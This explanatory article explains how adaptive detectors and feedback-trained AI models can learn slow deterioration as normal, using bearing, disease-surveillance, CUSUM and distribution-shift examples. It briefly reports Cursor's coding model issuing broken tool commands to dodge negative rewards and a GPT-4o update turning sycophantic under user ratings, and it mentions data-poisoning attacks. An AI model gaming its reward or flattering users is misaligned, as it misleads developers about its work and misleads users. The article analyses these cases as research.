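# Adaptive AI systems that learn a degrading environment as the new normal

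## What it means to learn a worsening environment as normal

Many AI systems keep updating their baseline for normal conditions after deployment, using the data they receive. This keeps them accurate as the world changes. But if conditions get worse slowly enough, the baseline shifts with them and no alarm goes off. Engineers who monitor machinery have known about this problem for years, and it now arises in language models that companies train on their users' reactions.

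In a hypothetical example, a detector monitors the temperature of a bearing in a wind turbine. Each month it re-learns, from the previous month's readings, how warm the bearing should be at a given wind speed and air temperature, and it raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1.5 degrees above that. The bearing is slowly wearing out and runs half a degree warmer every month, so each new reading is less than one degree above what the detector expects. After two years the bearing runs twelve degrees hotter than at the start, and the detector has raised no alarms. A detector that kept using the first month's readings as its baseline would have raised one in the fourth month.

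Suppose the bearing is sound, but a new sensor reads two degrees higher than the old one. The detector should adapt, or it will raise false alarms until somebody switches it off. But four months of wear also raise the reading by two degrees, so the two cases can't be distinguished by the size of the change alone.

The *baseline* is what a system currently treats as normal, and the *residual* is the difference between a new observation and what the baseline predicts. A *moving baseline* is one that the system re-estimates from recent data. A *fixed reference* is a standard that somebody set at a known time and that does not change with the data being judged. *Legitimate change* is change the system should adapt to because what people care about has not got worse, as with the new sensor. *Deterioration* is change the system should flag because it is for the worse by a stated standard, as with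 the worn bearing.

Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, make the same distinction for actual turbines. Recalibrated sensors, replaced components and mechanical wear all shift the data, but the model should not update on wear, because wear is what the operator wants to find. Martinez and colleagues add that these events look so different from one turbine to the next that it is hard to find a pattern showing when the model should update.

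### Why systems update at all

Never updating the detector's model would solve the bearing problem but create a larger one. When a machine moves to a new operating regime, a detector with an old model keeps classifying the new normal as a fault, which causes persistent false alarms, according to *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026).

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each of five industrial control system detectors that only one percent of its normal training data would exceed. They then applied the thresholds to later recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Four of the detectors flagged between 78.3 and 80.3 percent of the *normal* time points as anomalous. The fifth stayed at 1.3 percent, so the shift depends on the detector as well as on the plant. No operator will accept that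 many false alarms, and the obvious repair is to refit the reference to recent data. Shi and colleagues warn that refitting can absorb a long attack into the reference, even when the procedure pauses while alarms are elevated.

The other reason is labour. Martinez and colleagues estimate that a company running about ten models on each of a thousand turbines has 10,000 models to keep current, far too many for people to check by hand.

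An adaptive system can update in two ways. In what *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) calls blind adaptation, the system updates constantly, whether or not anything has changed. In informed adaptation, it updates only when a separate test detects a change. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for detectors that monitor computer operations, where the data change all the time. The invented bearing detector adapts blindly. Martinez and colleagues reject blind updating for fault detection outright, because the model then learns from failures too. Informed updating is safer, but if the test detects a change and the system refits itself to recent data from a worn bearing, it still learns wear as the new normal.

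### Three families of adaptive system

*Anomaly detectors* learn what normal data look like and flag departures. Han, Wang and colleagues explain in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that detectors in computer security typically train on normal data alone, and that any new software patch, device or protocol can change what normal data look like. The detector alone cannot distinguish a harmless change from a real anomaly, so somebody has to label samples.

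The baseline can be a very simple object. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence for software that tracks objects in video, keeps a running average of each signal it monitors, since twelve tracked objects are a lot on an empty road and ordinary at a busy junction. With each new value *x*, the estimate of normal, *μ*, becomes

μ_new = (1 − α) · μ_old + α · x

Here α is the *adaptation rate*, the weight each update gives to new data. At α = 0.1, a tenth of the new estimate comes from the latest frame and nine tenths from everything before it. TrackShield adds a frame to the average only if its anomaly score is low, which keeps out sudden oddities.

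*Models that developers train further, or adapt, on deployment data* make up another family. *Continual learning* means training a model further on data that arrive after its first training. *Test-time adaptation* is a lighter version, in which a deployed model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they come in. Developers usually use these methods because the world changes after training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives the example of facts that change after a language model's training cutoff. The system that Fallah, Naihin and colleagues present in *CLaaS* (2026) stores records of what a language-model agent did in deployment and trains the agent's weights on them in the background. The baseline in these systems is the model itself, that is, the relation between inputs and outputs that its current weights encode. An engineer can read *μ* directly, but finding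 out what a neural network currently treats as normal requires testing it and comparing its answers with those of an earlier copy, if one exists.

*Feedback-trained assistants* are language models that developers update on users' ratings, reactions or behaviour, so their baseline is roughly what users accept. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company puts a version of the model in front of users, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs the result through its test suites and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

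*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a small research system of this kind in which every step is visible. A small language model works through thirty tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words. A judge, which in some versions reads only the user's request and reaction, decides which attempts count as lessons. At night the model trains on the new lessons together with recent ones, up to the latest 150 examples, so old lessons fade as new ones arrive. This training window acts as a moving baseline, like the bearing detector's, but it contains accepted attempts instead of temperatures.

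Most language models do not learn while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety testing relies on this, because testers examine a fixed system. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used and changes to a deployed model's weights as a research topic. Composer is an intermediate case, because each version stays fixed while in service but may be replaced after an afternoon.

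### Where the decline comes from

The plainest source of decline is the world. Bearings wear, and patients get sicker.

Measurements can get worse even when the thing being measured does not change. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside physical equipment, lists both equipment ageing and sensor degradation as causes of the same statistical change. In an assistant trained on feedback, the users are in effect the sensor. Kongsilp notes that people are often polite about failures, thanking the assistant for trying and moving on. If users grew tired of complaining, their feedback would look better without any improvement in the assistant's work.

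Sometimes the system itself causes the decline. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) distinguish shifts that a deployed model causes, through the decisions people base on it, from shifts that would have happened anyway, and note that shifts in practice are rarely just one or the other. For example, when training Composer, Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. The model's own behavior had removed these failures from its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures.

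An attacker may also shift the data on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes valid drift from drift that an attacker injects into an adaptive system. It warns that an attacker can do this during a real change by feeding in examples that contradict what is happening.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. For example, adding a second thermometer exposes a failing sensor but does not help when a bearing is failing.

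### A worse environment or a worse model

Much of the research on changing data concerns something adjacent to the bearing problem. Bayram and colleagues use *model degradation* for the loss of accuracy that a model suffers in production as its surroundings change, and many detection methods watch the model's error rate for exactly this. A *harmful shift*, in the same spirit, is a change in the data that raises a model's error beyond a stated tolerance. Neither idea refers to the state of the world. The bearing example gives four combinations:

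| | Model's error stays low | Model's error rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment no worse** | Sound bearing, old sensor | New sensor, frozen detector |
| **Environment worse** | Worn bearing, monthly re-learning | Worn bearing, frozen detector |

The case at the lower left is the one that matters here. A study that measures only the model's error will count it as a success, because the detector predicts the failing bearing's temperature very well. Martinez and colleagues argue that in fault detection, prediction accuracy *should* fall when a fault appears, so the goal is to preserve the ability to detect faults. Evidence that updating keeps a model accurate is therefore weak evidence that updating is safe. If updating makes a model worse, that is relevant because a worse model may miss more, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the environment getting worse.

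### Two kinds of shift, and why neither means "worse"

Statisticians classify shifts in data by what has changed. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, which look different but have the same labels. In *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of moving the threshold above which a measured value counts as "positive", so that some positive examples become negative although nothing about the examples themselves has changed.

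For a detector that predicts bearing temperature from wind speed and air temperature, a hot summer is covariate shift. Wear is concept shift, because the bearing temperature reading is now higher at the same wind speed and air temperature. The new sensor is also concept shift, for the same reason, even though it and wear call for opposite responses.

This limits what even a perfect diagnosis could do. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, argues that an alarm without a diagnosis does not tell a system how to respond, and matches each kind of shift to an action: retrain if the relation has changed, reweight or recalibrate if only the inputs have. For keeping a classifier accurate the advice is sound. In one of Oda's experiments, retraining after a pure covariate shift used up 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.002. Applied to the worn bearing, "the relation has changed, so retrain" is precisely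 the mistake. Covariate shift is no more reliable as a sign that all is well. Imagine a hospital whose patients arrive sicker every year, while any given set of symptoms predicts the same outcome as before. The model stays right and the situation deteriorates. (Some concept shifts are also invisible without outcome data, since, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) observes, nothing computed from the inputs alone can register a change that leaves the inputs as they were.)

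A stream of readings can show that a number went up, but deciding whether that change is for the worse requires a standard that the data do not contain. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a health monitor whose data drift because the patient's health is improving or deteriorating, and both count as drift. In practice, people bring the standard with them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) sorts monitoring techniques into stages. In the first, labeled "Define", someone specifies what to monitor before collecting any evidence.

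For the bearing, the standard might be the manufacturer's temperature limit, and a maintenance log would show whether the sensor had been replaced. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) describes a very similar case, in which a system with a record of a sensor upgrade can learn to convert the new values to the old scale without changing its model. Engineers who monitor turbines and bridges rely on this kind of outside information.

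Degradation is harder to judge in assistants, because the obvious standard, user approval, is also a signal they train on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that among other changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The model became markedly more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions, but trials with a small share of users suggested that people liked it. User approval therefore showed no problem, but OpenAI applied a different standard and withdrew the update within days.

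Evidence on how adaptive systems handle slow decline comes from calculations and proofs, controlled experiments and simulations, observations of systems in use, and trials of remedies. Calculations and proofs give exact results for simplified settings, and results become less precise as the settings become more realistic. Few studies of any kind follow the whole process, from the environment getting worse to the system failing to raise an alarm.

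## How a moving baseline hides slow decline

The bearing detector re-learned its baseline from scratch every month. Many adaptive detectors instead update theirs gradually, mixing a little of each new reading into a running average. Even these detectors can miss a long decline indefinitely, and a short calculation shows under what conditions.

Take the running average that TrackShield uses, with *b* for the baseline and *x* for the readings:

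b(t) = (1 − α) · b(t−1) + α · x(t)

The residual is r(t) = x(t) − b(t−1), and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds kσ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise in the readings, and k is a number the engineer picks, usually 3. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), a chart with three-sigma limits on both sides gives a false alarm on 0.27 percent of readings, or one in about 370. A detector that watches only for rises gives half as many false alarms.

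Now let the signal rise by s at every step, and leave the noise out for a moment. The reading climbs by s, which widens the gap between reading and baseline. The baseline also moves a fraction α of the way towards the reading, which narrows it. Together:

r(t+1) = (1 − α) · r(t) + s

While the gap is small, it widens. But the baseline's catching-up is proportional to the gap, so at some point the two movements cancel. That happens when α · r = s, and the residual settles at

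r = s/α

It stays there for as long as the ramp lasts, however far the signal has travelled. If s/α is less than kσ, or equivalently if s is less than αkσ, the mean residual never reaches the alarm line. The baseline is following the signal at a constant distance, 1/α steps behind. (The bearing detector is roughly the case α = 1, with a residual of one month's wear. The same arithmetic lets a developer who compares each retrained model only with its predecessor accept a long run of small losses.)

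### Ten standard deviations without a clear alarm

Suppose α = 0.01, k = 3 and s = 0.002σ. After 5,000 steps the signal has moved by 10σ, a very large shift by the standards of quality control, but the mean residual is only 0.002σ / 0.01 = 0.2σ. It came within one percent of that value in the first 460 steps and has barely changed since.

Noise scatters single readings around the mean residual, so some cross the threshold by chance. With no ramp, about 0.14 percent of readings exceed 3σ. With the ramp, noise of only 2.8σ is enough to cross the threshold, and about 0.26 percent of readings do. Over 5,000 steps, that makes about 13 alarms instead of 7. An operator who counted the alarms and knew to expect seven might become suspicious, but that expected count is the kind of fixed reference the detector lacks.

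If the same 10σ change came in a single jump, the residual would start at 10σ and stay above the alarm line for about 120 steps while the baseline caught up. Statisticians call this catching-up *forecast recovery*. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, describes it as leaving a limited window in which to detect a lasting shift. In one of Tang's models, which is mathematically equivalent to the running average above with α = 0.1, the trace of a jump has practically gone after 50 readings. The window can be much shorter. *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts* (Dyer, Adams and Conerly, 2002) examines a process in which each value depends strongly on the one before. In that process, a lasting shift of one standard deviation produces an expected forecast error of 1.00 on the first reading and 0.05 on every later one.

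A ramp is a long series of tiny jumps, and the baseline has mostly adjusted to each one by the time the later ones arrive. The remaining gaps add up to s + s(1−α) + s(1−α)² + …, which is again s/α.

Some common safeguards don't help against slow decline. TrackShield excludes frames with high anomaly scores from its average, and an outbreak detector called Farrington Flexible gives past readings less weight if they were more than 2.58 standardised units above expectation. Both rules protect the baseline from sudden events. On the slow ramp, nearly every reading looks ordinary when it arrives, so it enters the baseline at full weight.

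A baseline that forecasts more accurately hides slow decline more completely. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, points out that averages without a trend term give biased forecasts when the data have a trend, and suggests adding a constant to correct them. But that bias is the only trace of slow decline left in the residual, so a baseline that has learned the slope correctly removes the remaining 0.2σ.

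### Moving windows and guard bands

Many detectors use a plain window of recent data instead of a weighted average. Public health has some of the best documented examples. The Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, is a set of rules that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to look for outbreaks in counts of symptoms or cases. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the formulas. Applied to daily counts, with Y(t) for today's count, they are:

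- C1 = (Y(t) − mean of the previous seven days) / standard deviation of those seven days, with an alarm above 3.
- C2 = the same, but with the seven days that ended three days ago, and an alarm above 3.
- C3 = the sum, over today and the two days before, of max(0, C2 − 1), with an alarm above 2.

The two days that C2 skips are a *guard band*, a gap between the baseline data and the data being tested. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* that the gap keeps the most recent counts out of the baseline, which could otherwise include a slowly growing outbreak.

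We can test the three rules on a noise-free count that climbs by s per day. By Nau's lag rule, an average of m readings trails a trend by (m+1)/2 steps. For C1's seven-day baseline that is four days, so today's count is 4s above the baseline average. The seven baseline values lie at −3s, −2s, −s, 0, s, 2s and 3s around their mean, so their standard deviation is √(28s²/6) = 2.16s. C1 is therefore 4s / 2.16s = 1.85.

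The slope s cancels out of the EARS statistic, so a count that climbs by one case a day and a count that climbs by a hundred a day both settle at 1.85, and neither raises an alarm. The running average could still detect a steep enough ramp because its alarm line used a fixed σ. EARS also re-estimates the spread from the window, so a steeper ramp raises the alarm line in proportion.

The guard band adds two days to the lag, so C2 settles at 6s / 2.16s = 2.78, which is closer to the threshold of 3 but still below it. One more day of guard band would have raised it to 3.24. C3 does raise an alarm, because each day contributes 1.78 and three days add up to 5.3, well over its threshold of 2.

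For the slow running average, a guard band of g steps raises the residual from s/α to s/α + gs. With the numbers used earlier, a two-step guard band raises it from 0.2σ to 0.204σ. Reaching 3σ would take a guard band of 1,400 steps, and the baseline would in effect be a fixed reference for that long.

Noise in real counts changes these results in both directions. It causes some C1 alarms that would not otherwise occur. Seven readings give a poor estimate of the spread, so C1 exceeds 3 on about 1.5 percent of days even when the data are flat and the noise is independent and bell-shaped. A ramp of half a standard deviation per day raises this to about 6 percent. Steeper ramps lower it again because the window's estimate of the spread grows with the slope, and at two standard deviations per day C1 hardly ever alarms.

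Noise makes C3 much less sensitive to slow ramps than the clean calculation suggested. The variance in the window is now roughly σ² + 4.67s², and on a slow ramp nearly all of it is noise. For C3 to reach 2 on a typical day, C2 must average 1.67, which requires a climb of about 0.35σ per day. At 0.05σ per day, C2 hovers around 0.3 and, apart from chance excursions, adds nothing to the sum, even though the count rises by 10σ in 200 days. Engineers can lower the threshold. China's automated outbreak system uses C3 for hand, foot and mouth disease and, according to *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, set the threshold at 1.3 in May 2010. By the same arithmetic, that lowers the slowest ramp C3 would typically detect to about 0.28σ per day.

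C3, the only one of the three rules that detects a clean ramp, also raised the most false alarms when Noufaily and colleagues ran the rules on simulated English health data with short outbreaks added. On days without an added outbreak, C1 raised no alarm 92.2 percent of the time, C2 83.4 percent and C3 81.2 percent, so C3 gave a false alarm on almost one in five of those days. Some of those alarms were responses to seasonal epidemics, which the study did not count as targets, and the rules ran on seven-day totals, so the figures would differ in other settings.

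### Adding up deviations from a fixed reference

Comparing one reading at a time with a limit wastes information. A thousand readings that are each slightly too high are strong evidence of a change, even if none of them is remarkable. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses that evidence. In its simplest form, for detecting a rise:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + (x(t) − μ₀)/σ − c)

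Here μ₀ is a fixed reference, the mean of the process when it was known to be healthy. At each step the procedure subtracts a small allowance c, so that the sum W falls back to zero when there is only ordinary noise. It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the data shift by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM raises an alarm 60 readings later. Halving the alarm threshold would have detected the shift sooner, but it would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

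On the slow ramp, with the common settings c = 0.5 and h = 5 and no noise, the sum stays at zero until the signal has risen by 0.5σ, at step 250. The excess then grows at every step, and the sum passes 5 at step 321, when the signal has risen by 0.64σ. Noise usually brings the alarm forward, since chance excursions start the sum earlier. The alarm is certain to come eventually because the reference stays fixed while the signal keeps rising. Accumulation makes it come much earlier, since a detector that compared single readings with the same reference would have to wait until step 1,500 for the mean to reach 3σ.

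The same running average can reveal a slow decline if it is compared with a fixed limit instead of serving as the baseline. In *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013), Polunchenko, Sokolov and Tartakovsky study a chart that computes the average b(t) above and raises an alarm when it crosses such a limit. With α = 0.01 and a limit at three of the average's own standard deviations, the average crosses the limit about 190 steps into the slow ramp. When the same average serves as the baseline, the ramp never triggers an alarm. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* notes that the literature recommends both this chart and CUSUM for detecting drift. Quality engineers also have a "moving centerline" chart, which uses the average as its centre line, and Mastrangelo and Brown propose enhancements to help it detect small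 upsets faster.

If CUSUM instead adds up the residuals from a moving baseline, how well it detects a decline depends on the level at which they settle. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, CUSUM with the settings above takes an average of 465 readings between false alarms, 139 readings to detect a constant offset of 0.25σ, and 38 to detect one of 0.5σ. A residual stuck at 0.2σ therefore makes alarms a few times more frequent, which is only weak evidence of a decline. Han and Tsung (2005) prove a related result in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*. When a change settles at a steady value, how CUSUM compares with a rival chart depends on whether that value is above or below a critical level.

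There is also an exact identity here. Each update moves the baseline by α times the residual. Adding up all the updates gives

sum of all residuals = (current baseline − first baseline) / α

The residuals still contain the decline, and their plain sum, with no allowance and no resetting to zero, records all of it. But computing that sum is the same as keeping the first baseline as a fixed reference and comparing today's baseline with it.

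Watkins and colleagues tested detection methods on Ross River virus notifications in Western Australia from 1991 to 2004, in which two epidemiologists had identified 15 outbreaks. With each method set to give a false alarm on about one quiet day in 200, C2 detected 8 of the 15. A CUSUM with the same seven-day baseline and two-day guard band detected 13. It detected all 15 with a 28-day baseline and 14 with a 56-day baseline. As in the calculations, accumulating deviations helped, and so did slowing the baseline down, up to a point. The evidence is thin, because the study covered one disease and only 15 outbreaks, and at this false alarm rate none of the pairwise differences in detection that it tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When an EARS rule caught an outbreak in its first week, it was quicker than the CUSUM. All of these CUSUMs estimated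 their reference from recent data, so the comparison doesn't test a fixed reference.

### What a fixed reference costs

If the readings rise by one standard deviation because of a new sensor instead of a worn bearing, nothing is wrong, but CUSUM's sum still grows by about 0.5 per reading. By JMP's figures, it raises an alarm after about ten readings on average, just as it would for one standard deviation of wear. If an operator silences the alarm and restarts the sum, another alarm follows about ten readings later, and this repeats until someone sets a new reference. CUSUM catches the ramp because it responds to every lasting departure from the reference, which includes many legitimate changes.

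In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), Tveten and Stakkeland monitor the winding temperatures of 45 electric motors on 15 ships. A model predicts each temperature from power, speed and cooling, and the detector tracks the residuals, which are the differences between measured and predicted temperatures. On several ships the residuals had shifted abruptly and stayed shifted, in one case by about seven degrees, because maintenance had changed the cooling. Tveten and Stakkeland correct for such shifts with a running average of past residuals, delayed by a guard band so that a developing fault doesn't enter it. They then inserted simulated overheating faults into the real data and, in one version, reversed the direction of the shifts so that the motors ran warmer.

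With the warmer motors, the detector that did not adapt raised 189 false alarms, and the one with the running average raised 4. However, the adaptive detector missed 95 of the simulated faults, while the non-adaptive one missed 58. With the real shifts, which were towards cooler motors, the non-adaptive detector missed more faults than the adaptive one, 68 compared with 30. Its model was still based on the old, higher temperatures, so an overheating motor looked normal for longer. A fixed reference can hide deterioration too, if a legitimate change has moved the signal away from the alarm threshold.

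The method relies on Tveten and Stakkeland's stated assumption that faults develop faster than drifts. Their simulated faults heat up by 0.62 degrees per minute, and a change must last more than a day to count as drift. The assumption is reasonable for the failure they want to detect. But if a motor warmed by 0.62 degrees per *month*, perhaps because dirt was building up in its cooling system, the method would treat the warming as drift, and the running average would absorb it.

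Whether a slow rise should cause an alarm is partly a matter of definition. One of Noufaily and colleagues' simulated series, modelled on out-of-hours consultations for bronchitis, climbs by about 20 percent a year. The climb counts as part of the normal background in the study, so a detector without a trend term scored badly for raising too many false alarms. Adding a trend term reduced the false alarms considerably, although they remained a particular problem on this series and two others. If the aim had been to detect the climb, the same change would have looked like a mistake. The two epidemiologists in the Ross River study faced a similar question. One had marked two periods of several months in which the disease stayed unusually common. The other thought it difficult to call them significant from the notifications alone, and they left the periods out.

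### Tuning the adaptation rate

The blind spot depends on α, so an engineer might look for a value that avoids it. The table compares the slowly rising signal with a harmless jump of 5σ, such as one caused by replacing a sensor. It uses an alarm line at 3σ and leaves out noise.

| Adaptation rate α | Ramps that stay below the line | Residual for a ramp of 0.002σ per step | Steps for which a harmless 5σ jump stays above the line |
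|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | slower than 0.3σ per step | 0.02σ | 5 |
| 0.01 | slower than 0.03σ per step | 0.2σ | 51 |
| 0.001 | slower than 0.003σ per step | 2σ | 511 |
| 0 (fixed reference) | none | grows without limit | all of them |

Making α ten times smaller makes the fastest ramp that stays hidden ten times slower, but it also makes the false alarms after a legitimate jump last ten times longer. At α = 0.001, the slow ramp from the example becomes visible, because a residual of 2σ puts about 16 percent of readings over the alarm threshold. But a ramp one-tenth as steep is then as well hidden as the first was at α = 0.01, and it also adds up to 10σ over 50,000 steps.

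Forecasters face the same choice for other reasons. The University of Texas teaching page *Exponential Smoothing* recommends an intermediate α, because a small value responds too slowly to real change and a large one passes too much noise into the forecast. That compromise minimises forecasting error, so it doesn't account for whether the change being followed is good or bad. Using two averages that adapt at different speeds, as the search monitor *MOSS* (2026) does with seven-day and thirty-day baselines, helps detect slower declines. But when the decline continues at a constant rate, the gap between the two averages also levels off.

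So tuning the adaptation rate moves the detector's blind spot but doesn't remove it. For any α above zero, the baseline can follow a slow enough decline indefinitely, and at α = 0 the detector no longer adapts. An engineer can still choose a good α if harmful changes are known to be fast and harmless ones slow, as on the ships, or if every decline that matters is at least as fast as some known rate. Those facts have to come from knowledge of the machine or the disease.

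Even with a fixed reference, small changes take longer to detect. Xie and colleagues give a lower bound on the average delay of any detection procedure, and CUSUM attains it when false alarms are very rare. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the shortest possible average delay.

### What the calculations assume

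All of this supposes a straight ramp, constant noise and a single signal.

Real declines can speed up or level off. The residual is roughly the recent slope divided by α, so wear that speeds up will eventually cross the alarm line. But the alarm comes late, and the residual leaves out the slow early decline that the baseline has already absorbed. A decline that levels off is harder to find afterwards, because the residual returns to zero and the detector's current state looks the same as it did when the machine was new.

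The noise can also change. If the readings become more scattered while σ keeps its old value, alarms become more frequent, which may be useful if the machine is failing. If the detector re-estimates σ, as EARS does, the extra scatter becomes part of the baseline too. Successive readings are also often correlated, and Mastrangelo and Brown note that this increases false alarms on ordinary charts. The percentages given here assume independent noise, so they will be too low for many real sensors.

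Averaging several sensors can reveal a decline that is too small to detect in one. If the sensors decline together and their noise is independent, averaging reduces the noise but not the offset. With an offset of 0.2σ in each sensor, it would take 225 sensors to bring the average residual up to three of its own standard deviations. Few machines have that many independent measurements of the same fault.

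The formula s/α also requires the baseline to be a number. A language model that trains on its users' reactions has no single α, and its baseline is spread over billions of weights. The calculation shows how such a model can absorb a decline if each update follows recent data and nothing else keeps the model from drifting, but it can't be used to work out how fast a decline would have to be to avoid being absorbed.

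## What a data stream cannot reveal about its own decline

Tuning a detector helps it use the information in its data, but some of what an operator wants to know isn't in the data, no matter how much is collected. Proofs of this exist for several cases.

### One set of readings, three explanations

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer who has no correct answers from a new environment cannot determine a model's accuracy there without assuming something about how the environment changed. This holds even if the developer knows everything about the old environment, including the correct answers, and everything about the new inputs.

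For example, a workshop might have a sensor that reads each bearing's vibration as low or high, and a model that labels the bearing good if the reading is low and worn if it is high. Mechanics used to open every bearing, and they found that half were worn. Good bearings read low 90 percent of the time, and worn ones 30 percent. So 60 percent of all bearings read low and the model mislabeled 20 percent (15 percent were worn with a low reading, and 5 percent were good with a high one).

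Then the mechanics stop opening bearings, and the share of low readings falls to 42 percent. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Share of bearings that are worn | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 20% |
| Covariate shift: more high readings, but each reading means what it used to | 61.25% | 17.75% |
| Label shift: more worn bearings, but sound and worn ones read as they used to | 80% | 26% |
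| A new sensor turns 30 percent of low readings into high ones | 50% | 29% |

Under covariate shift, a bearing with a low reading still has a 25 percent chance of being worn, and one with a high reading still has a 12.5 percent chance of being sound. With 42 percent of readings low, the error is 0.42 × 0.25 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 0.1775. Under *label shift*, the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Sound bearings still give low readings 90 percent of the time and worn ones 30 percent, so the worn share w must satisfy 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.42. This gives w = 0.8 and an error of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

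All three explanations produce the same stream of readings, so collecting more readings can't tell them apart. Knowing the error rate wouldn't be enough either. Under covariate shift, the model's error has gone down even though more bearings are worn, and the error is highest under the explanation in which the bearings haven't changed.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose two explanations fit the same inputs but differ, for some inputs, in how often the bearing is worn. A model that predicts "sound" wherever explanation A has more wear than explanation B, and "worn" wherever A has less, makes more errors under A than under B, and no method can return both error rates from the same data.

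The proof uses a model chosen to suit the argument, so it doesn't show that every model has this problem. Garg and colleagues state, for a worked example, that the covariate-shift and label-shift errors differ for every classifier, but this is too strong. If sound bearings read low 80 percent of the time and worn ones 20 percent, and half were worn to begin with, the error is 20 percent under both kinds of shift. An operator could then rely on that figure, but only after ruling out a new sensor and every other explanation.

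A system can be cautious without new labels, but its output becomes less informative. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return several plausible labels when they are unsure. Returning every label is always safe but gives the user no information. They prove that a rule which stays reliable in two indistinguishable environments must return more labels than necessary in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. The equivalent for a fault detector is an alarm that goes off too often.

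### What labels and assumptions buy

New labels remove the ambiguity. If the mechanics open 400 bearings chosen at random, error rates of 17.75 and 26 percent lie about four standard errors apart, and the same inspection shows how many bearings are worn. However, in the setting that Han, Qu and colleagues analyse, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many labels.

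The alternative is to assume that only certain kinds of shift can occur. If the developer knows that the shift is purely a covariate shift or a label shift, the arithmetic above gives the error. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) extends this to *sparse joint shift*, in which the outcomes and a few of the inputs change together and the other inputs keep the same relation to them. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but those who leave in any given state otherwise look the same as before. The new error rate can then be worked out from unlabelled data, provided that at most half of the inputs shift and the unchanged inputs differ enough between outcomes.

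Unlabelled data can refute an assumption such as label shift but can't confirm it. If the share of low readings had fallen to 20 percent, label shift alone couldn't have explained it, because even a batch of only worn bearings gives low readings 30 percent of the time. But either label shift or the new sensor could fully explain the actual share of 42 percent.

### A bet that the order matters

A monitor can also aim lower and test only whether anything has changed. *Conformal test martingales* do this with a guarantee about false alarms. They are a bet against the hypothesis that the order of the data carries no information, so that any reordering would have been equally likely. Statisticians call this hypothesis *exchangeability*. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the procedure:

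1. Give each observation a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction.
2. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, and express the rank as a number p between 0 and 1. If the order carries no information, every rank is equally likely, so the values of p spread evenly and are independent of one another.
3. Bet that they don't spread evenly, starting with a capital of 1. A simple bet on high ranks multiplies the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5). A p of 0.9 turns 1 into 1.4, and a p of 0.1 turns it into 0.6. If the ranks do spread evenly, the bet neither gains nor loses on average.
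4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance of this ever happening under exchangeability is at most 1/c. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to one percent.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran them on a further 1,100 white wines, and then switched the stream to red. With a random forest, the capital rose to about 10⁷⁰.

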